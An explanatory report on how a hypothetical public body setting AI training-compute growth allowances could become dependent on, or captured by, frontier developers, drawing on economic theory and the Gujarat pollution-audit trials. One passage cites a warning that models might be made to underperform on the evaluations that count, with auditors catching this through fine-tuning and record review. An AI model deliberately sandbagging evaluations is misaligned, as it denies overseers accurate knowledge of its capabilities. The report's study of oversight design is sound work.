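# Regulatory capture and information dependence in a body that sets AI compute allowances

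## The decision a compute growth authority would make, and what it would depend on

A compute growth authority would be a public body that decides each year how fast the computing power used to train the most capable AI models may grow. No national or international body of this kind exists. The idea follows from proposals to slow AI development so that safety research and public institutions can keep up, because someone would have to choose the growth rate each year unless a law fixed it permanently. The rate would matter a great deal to a handful of companies, which also hold most of the information needed to choose it well.

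### Training compute as a lever

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of those operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

Models trained with more compute have generally been better. Scaling laws, the curves fitted to this relationship, show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Capabilities improve less evenly, with sudden jumps on some tasks. The article's case for regulating compute therefore rests more on practicality than on how precisely compute predicts capability. Developers cannot train without compute, they can estimate how much they will use before a run begins, and others can in principle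 verify the amount afterwards. The cost of compute also keeps small companies and universities outside the rules.

Setting allowances by capability in advance is harder, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for setting ceilings low. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and let governments revise both figures later.

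Compute is still only a proxy for capability. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, refinements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some match a more than twentyfold increase. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter and giving officials the power to update it. The European Commission has that power over the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. But crossing that threshold only triggers duties such as testing and incident reporting, whereas a compute growth authority would stop developers from training larger models.

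### The 0.2 proposal and actual growth

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an essay published in March 2023, proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this would limit growth to a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year. The essay took the figure from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla. It modelled the idea on the 2°C climate target, as a shared goal for people to support, with no agency or enforcement attached.

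Actual growth is far faster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a rate of 4 to 5 times a year over the preceding decade. The November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, a page maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. The page also has figures for the chips behind that growth.

| Quantity | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
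|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit on the largest training run | 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 0.7 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 0.40 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 0.17 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound quickly. The essay's limit starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and reaches about 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026. Fivefold yearly growth from the same start would make the 2026 limit about a hundred times as high. By the essay's estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the limit would not have allowed until 2029.

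The last row of the table suggests how the limit would affect spending. Chips deliver about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so a developer that grew its largest run by 58 per cent would need to spend only about 6 per cent more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are currently rising by a factor of 3.5 each year. A company planning for that growth would have a strong interest in whether the authority chose 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5.

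Newer proposals would have officials adjust the rules over time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's follow-up for the United States alone, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), would regulate how companies divide their compute. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The government would measure how capable the leading models were becoming and adjust the minimums accordingly. A reader of the 2023 essay had suggested something similar, a compute limit adjusted by a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

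### One year's decision

A compute growth authority would have to set next year's compute allowance, the most computing power it will permit for a training run, or for a developer, in that period. It would have few models to consider, since Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. The difficulty would be learning what it needs to know about each one.

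The authority would begin with the compute that each developer used last year. The developer has the exact figure. If it rents its chips, an official could calculate a second figure from the cloud company's billing records. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI typically get their computing power from their parent companies. In those cases, no independent seller has a second set of records, and outsiders have to estimate. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the largest systems. It adds that training compute can still be estimated independently, which is true for trends. To set an allowance, however, the authority would need a figure for a single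 company's training run, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* can give only wide intervals for models whose developers disclose too little.

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public and found training compute among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain some of the drop, but not all of it, since AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Legal reporting duties help only partly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's rules nor the American order of 2023, since revoked, included an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate.

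The authority would also have to decide what to count, because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final large run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including for synthetic data and fine-tuning. A developer would gain by underreporting its compute if every run faced the same ceiling, but by overreporting it if the authority let each developer grow from its own past level. In the second case, inflating the baseline by 58 per cent would give the developer the equivalent of a full year of growth.

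The decision would also depend on how capable the models are. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, although Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions. Outside evaluators today see models that a developer has trained but not released only if the developer agrees. The authority would care most about these unreleased models, since they show how capable released models will be some months later. AI Futures Project wants auditors to see the test results of internal models, and warns that companies might try to make their models underperform in the tests that count. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on the relevant tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research records, both of which require deep access to the company.

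Gains in algorithmic efficiency are the least certain input and could easily be the most important. Under the 2023 essay's preferred measure, an innovation that cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor raises the counted size of later models by the same factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. Put those figures into a strict 0.2 OOM limit and the physical compute allowance has to shrink every year:

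| Yearly efficiency gain | Next year's physical compute, as a share of this year's |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 79% |
| 10 times | 16% |
| 50 times | 3% |

So one disputed input changes the answer by a factor of 25. The calculation is harsher than the essay's wording implies, because the essay refers to major algorithmic innovations, while the Epoch AI estimate also includes better training data, which probably accounts for much of it. But following the essay's wording would require the authority to decide which improvements count, and the people who know how much each one contributed work for the developers. They would also know that a low estimate means a larger allowance.

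Finally, the authority would need to judge the state of safeguards, since good protections are the main argument for letting growth speed up. It would want to know what incidents had occurred inside the company, how much compute went to safety work, and whether the developer had trained its model merely to look safer. The developer holds all of this information. AI Futures Project argues that a regulator would struggle even to tell safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows more and partly because much research is both. It proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research, so that a company that passes off capability research as safety research would give the results to its rivals.

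### Data, staff and money

A regulator has information dependence when it relies on the firms it regulates for the facts it needs to make decisions. The authority would depend heavily on developers in this way for its yearly decision. In-house evaluation capacity (its own staff, computing power and legal access) would reduce this dependence but not end it, because the authority would still have to ask developers which models exist.

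The authority would also depend on industry for some of its staff. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so most people with direct experience of training a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer, a company at or near the highest capability of the day. An authority could recruit from universities and train its own people, but it would probably want some staff with that experience too. This would create a revolving door, in which staff move between regulator and industry in either direction. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may be lenient with it, or may work harder to show the developer how much they know.

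Thorough evaluations of a frontier model are slow and expensive. A legislature could fund them from taxes, or the authority could charge developers a user fee. A fee would spare the public budget, but the authority's income would then depend on a few companies' willingness to pay and perhaps on their growth. In-kind help raises the same worry, because a developer that lends an evaluator computing power can stop lending it.

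### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts repeatedly steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. An allowance that turns out too high does not by itself show capture.

An authority might let compute double in a year when, with full information, it would have allowed growth of 58 per cent. It may have made a mistake. Estimates of efficiency gains range from 2 to 50 times a year, so even an able, independent staff would often be wrong, but over several years they should sometimes allow too much and sometimes too little. Or the authority may have relied on a developer's figures because nobody else had any. This information dependence can exist without capture, since the developer may report honestly or the staff may know how far to discount its figures. It becomes a problem when the developer learns which figures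 affect the decision, a situation that economists have modelled formally.

Political pressure is a separate case. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax its limits if China sped up, and a president who ordered this would raise the allowance without any developer having asked. The distinction is less clear if developers lobbied the president first. Cultural capture fits the definition least well, because regulators come to share the industry's outlook through common background, status or friendship, possibly without anyone intending it.

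The familiar kind of bias would make the allowance too generous to everybody. The authority would accept low estimates of efficiency gains and hopeful accounts of safeguards, and the whole frontier would move faster than it should. Bias could also produce an allowance that is strict in total but shared out in a way that protects the companies already ahead. Suppose one developer's largest run used ten times the compute of another's. If each may increase its largest run by 58 per cent a year, the ratio stays at ten indefinitely, and a newcomer with no past runs has no baseline to grow from.

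This problem arose with the 2023 essay even though no lobbyists were involved. A reader objected that a ceiling below GPT-4's level would leave every company without a GPT-4 in second place until 2029, and wanted the limit set at the existing frontier instead. The essay favored an early baseline because one fixed on the day of negotiation rewards whoever delays the negotiation. Both arguments seem right, and an incumbent could use either.

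Scarce permits would also be valuable to whoever received them free. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan's scenario for 2032, in which countries cap the growth of robot and compute production at a factor of 4 a year and a permit for a single robot costs about $200,000. A uniform compute limit would bear on all frontier companies equally, which AI Futures Project counts as an advantage of compute-based limits, but allowances that officials set company by company would not. A researcher who looked only at how strict the total was would miss this second bias, in how the total is divided among companies.

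### Where evidence can come from

No compute growth authority has ever made a decision, so nobody can compare its allowances with what better-informed or more independent officials would have chosen, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Economic theory can help identify when a regulator should believe an interested firm, and researchers can run experiments that change who picks and pays an inspector and measure the effect on the reports. In carbon markets and bank supervision, there are cases where someone later checked firms' own figures against measurements. Evidence about staff and money comes from regulators' careers and from comparisons between agencies that are funded by fees and agencies that are not, though people choose their careers and legislatures choose their funding models for reasons that make both kinds of evidence harder to interpret. Rulemaking files record who commented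 and who got a meeting. Official inquiries reconstruct in detail how a regulator came to rely on an industry, but they usually follow serious failures and so provide little evidence about regulators that relied on one without disaster. Experts have also given their views in interviews and proposed competing designs for an AI regulator. The outside evaluators now working with AI companies are the closest match in subject matter, but they have no power to set allowances.

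## What economic theory predicts about a regulator that learns from the firms it regulates

A developer facing a limit on compute might lobby to remove it, or might come to favor it if it kept new rivals out. Economists have taken the second possibility seriously since 1971, when Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain the regulation they operate under and gain from it.

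### Control of entry

Stigler started from the fact that only the state can lawfully coerce people. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its products or fix prices. He expected any industry with enough political influence to try to control entry, because newcomers tend to compete away the other benefits.

Stigler's main example was the quotas that then restricted US oil imports. He estimated that they cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. By his account, $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. The government also gave the quotas away, when an auction or a tariff would have brought the profit to the treasury.

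A compute allowance would resemble those quotas. If the authority divided a fixed total among developers in proportion to their past use and did not let them trade, a newcomer would need an official to grant it an allowance. Airlines needed similar permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, when Stigler wrote his article, had not approved a single new trunk carrier since 1938. If developers could trade, a newcomer could buy an allowance, but it would be paying established rivals for something they had received free, and with so few sellers, they might refuse. An auction would charge every developer and give the money to the public, so leading developers might oppose it more strongly than they opposed the limit itself.

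Stigler thought regulation sometimes favours small firms over large ones. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He described this as typical of industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few firms, so the leading ones might do better than the large refiners did.

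He also argued that voters put up with such arrangements because each favour costs a voter too little to be worth studying, while the industry that wants it will work to unseat a politician who refuses. Few voters would notice if an authority chose 0.3 OOM a year over 0.2, but every frontier developer would.

The evidence for this theory was mixed even in Stigler's own article. His figures on truck weight limits in the 1930s fit it well, since states were stricter where trucks competed more closely with railways. His figures on which states licensed occupations early were much weaker, with over half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. One objection, made in a reappraisal by ProMarket (2021), is that industries have opposed too many new regulations to have plausibly acquired them all. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a softer version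 from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which even a useful safety rule can favour large firms because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily. This happened with drug approval and with American banking rules after 2010.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) expects the first companies in the AI market to also be the first to gain political influence. They could then lobby for technical standards that favor their own methods, and later entrants would have a reason to copy those methods so that nobody could turn the standards against them. A compute rule could have the same effect if it counted one way of using compute more leniently than another.

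### An agency that can keep quiet

Stigler treated the state more or less as a seller of favours and said little about a regulator that knows something the legislature does not. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled that case in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, which they circulated in 1988 and published in 1991. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm.

1. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency investigates, and with some probability it finds proof. Otherwise it finds nothing.
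2. The legislature, which knows neither the costs nor what the agency found, sets the rules for paying the firm and the agency.
3. The firm may offer the agency something in return for silence.
4. The agency either shows its proof or says that it found nothing. It cannot forge proof.

A firm with low costs would pay the agency to stay silent about them. If the legislature does not know that costs are low, the firm can pose as a high-cost firm, collect the more generous payment and do less work for it. The most it would pay for silence is the extra profit it makes this way. A firm with high costs would pay nothing, because it makes no extra profit whatever the agency says.

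Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list subtler payments, including the hope of a later job, friendly treatment, a promise not to criticise the agency in public, and help from politicians whom the firm supports. These are all inefficient, in that the firm gives up more than the agency gains. The legislature can prevent a deal if

To buy the agency's silence, a firm must give it benefits worth at least as much as the reward the agency would get for showing its proof. The firm gains nothing from doing this if that reward, multiplied by the firm's cost of giving the agency $1 of benefit, is at least as large as the value of silence to the firm.

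Suppose that hiding a finding is worth $100 million to a developer, and that the developer must spend $4 to give the agency a benefit worth $1. It can then offer the agency a benefit worth at most $25 million, so the legislature must reward disclosure with at least that much. If a cooling-off period raised the developer's cost from $4 to $10, a reward of $10 million would be enough. Laffont and Tirole note that such limits on officials' later jobs also have a drawback, because an industry's experts are scarce.

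No government is likely to pay officials $10 million for a finding, though promotion, budget and reputation can also serve as rewards. The model's other remedy, reducing what a firm gains from the agency's silence, is probably more practical. In the paper, the legislature moves the contract closer to one that reimburses costs. A low-cost firm then gains less by posing as a high-cost one, but a firm that really has high costs has less reason to cut them. For compute, a legislature could confine each year's growth to between 0.15 and 0.25 OOM whatever the agency found. Suppressing a finding would then be worth much less than if the finding could move growth anywhere from 0 to 0.5 OOM. However, the authority could not respond fully to real danger or to a real improvement in safeguards.

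In this model the legislature does best by making every side deal unprofitable, so nobody pays a bribe. It does this by rewarding the agency and by setting rules that respond less to evidence than they otherwise would. An investigator looking for bribes would find none and would miss these effects. Laffont and Tirole also find that the low-cost firm earns less profit than it would if it could not influence the agency. Developers might therefore benefit from supporting safeguards against their own influence, although each would probably prefer safeguards that bound only the others.

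In their model, an interest group has more power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance, because the favor an agency can offer is to withhold what it knows. In their example, an environmental group wants the firm to produce less, and an uninformed legislature orders less production. The group and the firm both gain from the agency's silence, so both press it to keep quiet. This may change if the legislature can shut the firm down. The same reasoning suggests that the default matters for a compute authority. If the law allows normal growth unless the agency finds danger, developers gain when the agency keeps quiet. If the law allows no growth until the agency finds that safeguards are adequate, developers want it to report what it has found, and a group that wants AI development to stop would gain from silence.

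An agency with more in-house evaluation capacity finds proof more often, which is the reason to build that capacity. Finding proof more often also gives firms more reason to pay the agency off, so the need for protection against side deals grows with the agency's skill. A side deal does not require a payment from a firm if the agency's income comes from fees that grow with the allowance.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a well-meaning legislature. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification but defend it as a first step. They add that if nobody in the system is well-meaning, it may be beneficial to limit what regulators are allowed to do. Their companion paper on regulatory institutions (Laffont and Tirole 1989, in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*) examines how such limits change an agency's incentive to side with an interest group.

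### Reports that nobody can check

The agency in that model can hide proof but cannot invent it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists generally divide the subject between models in which people can withhold information but not lie and models in which they can say anything. A compute authority would receive some information that is hard to fake, such as billing records for rented chips. If it knows that a record exists, it can treat a refusal to show it as bad news. It would also receive claims that come without proof, such as a developer's forecast of how capable its next model will be or its opinion that its safeguards will hold.

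The standard model of such statements, known as cheap talk, comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the highest safe allowance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. The authority wants to permit exactly that level, and the developer wants *b* more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual allowance and the one it wants. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) use the same set-up for a manager who wants to invest more of the shareholders' money than they would.

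Suppose *b* is 0.1, meaning a developer wants an allowance 0.1 above its safe level. If the authority believed every figure, a developer with a safe level of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the authority expected this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on until the authority could learn nothing from exact figures.

Rough statements can still convey information. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the authority takes these to mean below 0.3 and above 0.3. The authority would then allow the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose safe level is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer with a lower safe level does better by saying "low", and one with a higher safe level does better by saying "high". Neither side therefore has reason to change what it does. At this value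 of *b*, no other dividing line works, and a third range is not possible. In general, a single dividing line has to be at ½ − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. At that value and above, the report conveys nothing, and the authority might as well allow 0.5 every time.

The table compares this sceptical authority with a trusting one that accepts the developer's figure as it stands. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

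| Developer wants this much more (*b*) | What a report can convey to a sceptical authority | Sceptical authority's typical error | Trusting authority's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above | 0.13 | 0.05, always too high |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.10, always too high |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20, always too high |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.25, always too high |
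| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.30, always too high |

The sceptical authority loses precision but is right on average. The trusting authority is biased, but its typical error is smaller when *b* is below about 0.29. This is a bit surprising, since accepting the developer's figure amounts to letting the developer set its own allowance. But if the two sides want nearly the same thing, the authority gains more accuracy from the developer's knowledge than it loses from the developer's bias.

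But the calculation treats allowing too much compute as no worse than allowing too little, and the reason for having an authority is that too much is worse. At *b* = 0.1, the trusting authority always sets the allowance 0.1 above the safe level. The sceptical authority sets it too high only half the time, but by as much as 0.35, when it hears "high" and the safe level is just above 0.3. Neither approach is attractive, and the authority would do better to reduce *b*, for instance by making developers pay for harm their models cause, or to check the figures.

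Asking several developers may not help much. If one ceiling applies to all of them, they all want it higher, and their exaggerations do not cancel out. Callander cites work with Hongyi Li in which policymakers struggle to extract what AI firms know about harms, especially in more competitive markets. He is more hopeful about a politically divided industry, because rivals might reveal information by lobbying against each other. Such lobbying seems more likely if each firm has its own allowance, since each developer would gain if the authority cut a rival's share. A rival's accusation is also cheap talk, but officials can use it to decide which records to ask for.

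### How a small bias compounds

Crawford and Sobel's model covers a single decision, but the authority would make one every year. If it applied each year's growth rate to the previous allowance, its errors would compound.

With a target of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the allowance should grow to 10 times its starting level in five years. If developers persuade the authority that 0.3 OOM a year is just as safe, the allowance will instead reach about 32 times its starting level, or 3.2 times what it should be. At the target rate, reaching that level would take seven and a half years.

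If the authority also makes its own unbiased measurement and gives it half the weight, the yearly overstatement falls from 0.1 to 0.05 OOM, and the excess after five years falls from a factor of 3.2 to 1.8. This measurement can be useful without being very precise. If it is off by 0.1 OOM in a typical year, but too high about as often as too low, the errors partly cancel. An authority that relied on it completely would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7 after five years.

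Developers can anticipate averaging and adjust their reports to offset it. A developer that wants 0.3, and knows that its own figure counts for half, can report 0.4. If the authority's figure is 0.2, the average is 0.3, and the authority gains nothing by averaging. In-house measurement therefore works better as a check with consequences than as half of an average. For example, the authority could investigate any figure that differed from its own by more than 0.1, and disregard the developer's figure if the developer could not explain the gap.

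An authority that built its own laboratory might also hear less from developers. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the decision maker in Crawford and Sobel's model its own unbiased signal and found that this can make the expert's reports less informative. This is a reason to secure legal access to developers' records as well, since records do not depend on developers' willingness to talk.

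### Firms that hold back

So far the developer has known the truth and chosen what to report. When the authority sets next year's limit from this year's results, the developer can also change the results. Economists call this the ratchet effect. According to Bhaskar (2014), it was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. A factory that met or beat its target received a higher one the next year, so its manager had a reason not to do too well. Weitzman worked out the incentive in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

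Suppose a factory earns a $1 bonus for each unit it produces above target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway towards the last result. One extra unit earns $1 now but raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the bonuses lost in later years are worth about 83 cents today. The net gain is only about 17 cents, so the manager may well decide that the extra unit is not worth the effort.

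A compute authority would create the same problem if good results led to tighter limits. Suppose a developer finds a method that gets ten times as much out of the same compute. If it disclosed the method under a strict limit that counts efficiency gains, its physical allowance would fall to a tenth and it would be no better off. Using the method secretly would give it the full tenfold advantage. It could also delay using the method in any model that outsiders can test. If each developer's allowance instead grew from its own past compute, the incentive would reverse, and a developer might use more compute than it needs and overreport its use.

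Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* describes a reform meant to encourage candour by basing a manager's bonus on how ambitious the factory's target was, as well as on whether the factory met it. The equivalent for compute would let a developer keep part of any gain it disclosed. If the authority tightened the allowance by half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, a developer that disclosed a tenfold improvement would keep a 3.2-fold advantage. Hiding the improvement would preserve the full tenfold advantage, so the authority would also need some chance of catching developers that hid their methods. Because developers would keep part of each disclosed gain, the frontier would also advance faster than the authority's target.

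The authority could instead promise not to adjust the rate. If the rate is fixed for five years, firms have no reason to hide progress to influence next year's limit. But the promise is hard to believe, because an authority that learned of an unexpected danger in the second year would surely want to break it, and most people would want it to. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole study planners who cannot bind themselves and who revise their schemes as firms reveal information. To get firms to reveal anything, such a planner may have to offer them better terms than it would otherwise choose.

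### Proving capture

All these models describe what firms have reason to do. Whether they did it to a particular agency is a question of evidence, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars have been careless about it. In their view, anyone who claims that capture has occurred ought to

- say what policy would serve the public interest, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
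- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted, knowingly and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Stigler's method would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because he advised researchers to infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reply, following the economist Roger Noll, that every regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners will always find them. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission would come to see things the railways' way. Writers have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction. Carpenter and Moss consider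 the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case to meeting their standard, but even that case lacks sufficient proof of what the airlines did and intended.

A compute authority would be a hard case too. Suppose industry pressure led it to allow 0.1 OOM too much each year, and honest mistakes of about the same size also pushed each decision up or down. After five years, the average excess would be only a little over twice its standard error of 0.045 OOM. That is barely enough to tell bias from chance, and it assumes that somebody knows the right allowances. Proof of intent would have to come from documents, such as an internal forecast that differed from the one the developer sent the authority. An authority could make the test easier by publishing its reasoning and its own estimates before hearing from developers.

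Carpenter and Moss wrote that many claims of capture had been "neither demonstrated nor disproved", and the debate about AI has produced more of them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, observe that most commentators on AI use the term in Stigler's sense, for large companies that welcome strict rules as a barrier to newcomers. They question whether some of the accusations are sincere, particularly those that serve the interests of the company making them. Claims of capture are also used to argue against regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler and the risk of capture by large technology companies among the reasons to rely on general law and pass few laws specific to AI. Carpenter and Moss note that firms can also use their influence to weaken or remove rules, so deregulation may itself be what the industry wanted.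 They call this corrosive capture, and an overly generous compute allowance would be an example.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. It is especially likely to miss cultural capture, because it still requires proof that firms deliberately set out to shape officials' outlook. A high standard of proof makes sense for accusing an agency of capture, but less sense for deciding whether to have a cooling-off period. A legislature can adopt one because the incentive exists, without waiting for a scandal.

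Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than with no regulation, and strong if it would be better off without that regulator. If slower growth is in the public interest, an authority that developers had persuaded to raise its limit on compute growth from 0.2 to 0.3 OOM a year would be weakly captured, since compute has been growing much faster than that without a limit.

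## Controlled experiments on who chooses and pays the checker

Laffont and Tirole's model explains why a checker might keep quiet about a firm that can reward silence, but it does not show how often this happens. Four economists measured how often it happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who reported on their pollution. They then changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half the factories in their sample.

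### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their auditors, much as companies pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

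As safeguards, the scheme limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the audits so little that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

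Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one:

- A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
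- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particulates, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors favoured figures between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

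| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they think those readings were genuine.

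The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was just over the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected officials to act on them.

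### What the trial can and cannot attribute

A random draw decided which plants joined the new system, so the trial is strong evidence that the four changes together made auditors report more honestly. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, whatever the fee.

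There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and repeat readings. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been repeated. The researchers randomised neither comparison, so other causes are possible.

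The new system is unlikely to have worked simply by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by the draw than at plants that had hired it. For a compute authority, this suggests that recruiting evaluators of good character may matter less than deciding who can hire and dismiss them.

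With the bonus, the best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. That may have been enough because false reports cost so little. A frontier developer facing a tighter allowance would pay far more for an auditor's silence than a textile mill would, so Laffont and Tirole's reward for disclosure would have to be much larger.

3ie, which supported the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that Gujarat's revised audit scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, set fees and repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains could fade if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

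### Bias without a bribe

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false, but a checker can also favour a client sincerely. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) assigned laboratory participants to one side of a transaction and asked for their judgement. Participants favoured their own side, both in public statements and in private judgements that the researchers rewarded for objectivity. The public and private answers matched closely, which suggests that people believed what they said.

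Laboratory participants have no professional reputation to protect, so the size of the effect may not carry over to working evaluators. The mechanism is still worrying for AI because evaluators make many judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying to get a model to do a task. If they sincerely believe their biased judgements, a bonus for accuracy may not remove the bias. Random assignment and central payment are more likely to work because they weaken the evaluator's attachment to the client.

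### More inspections

A compute authority might try to avoid the problem by sending more inspectors of its own. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second Gujarat trial, which doubled the rate of official inspections at 480 plants and compared them with 480 others. The extra visits went to plants at random. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspection reports came from the treatment group (Duflo and colleagues, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018).

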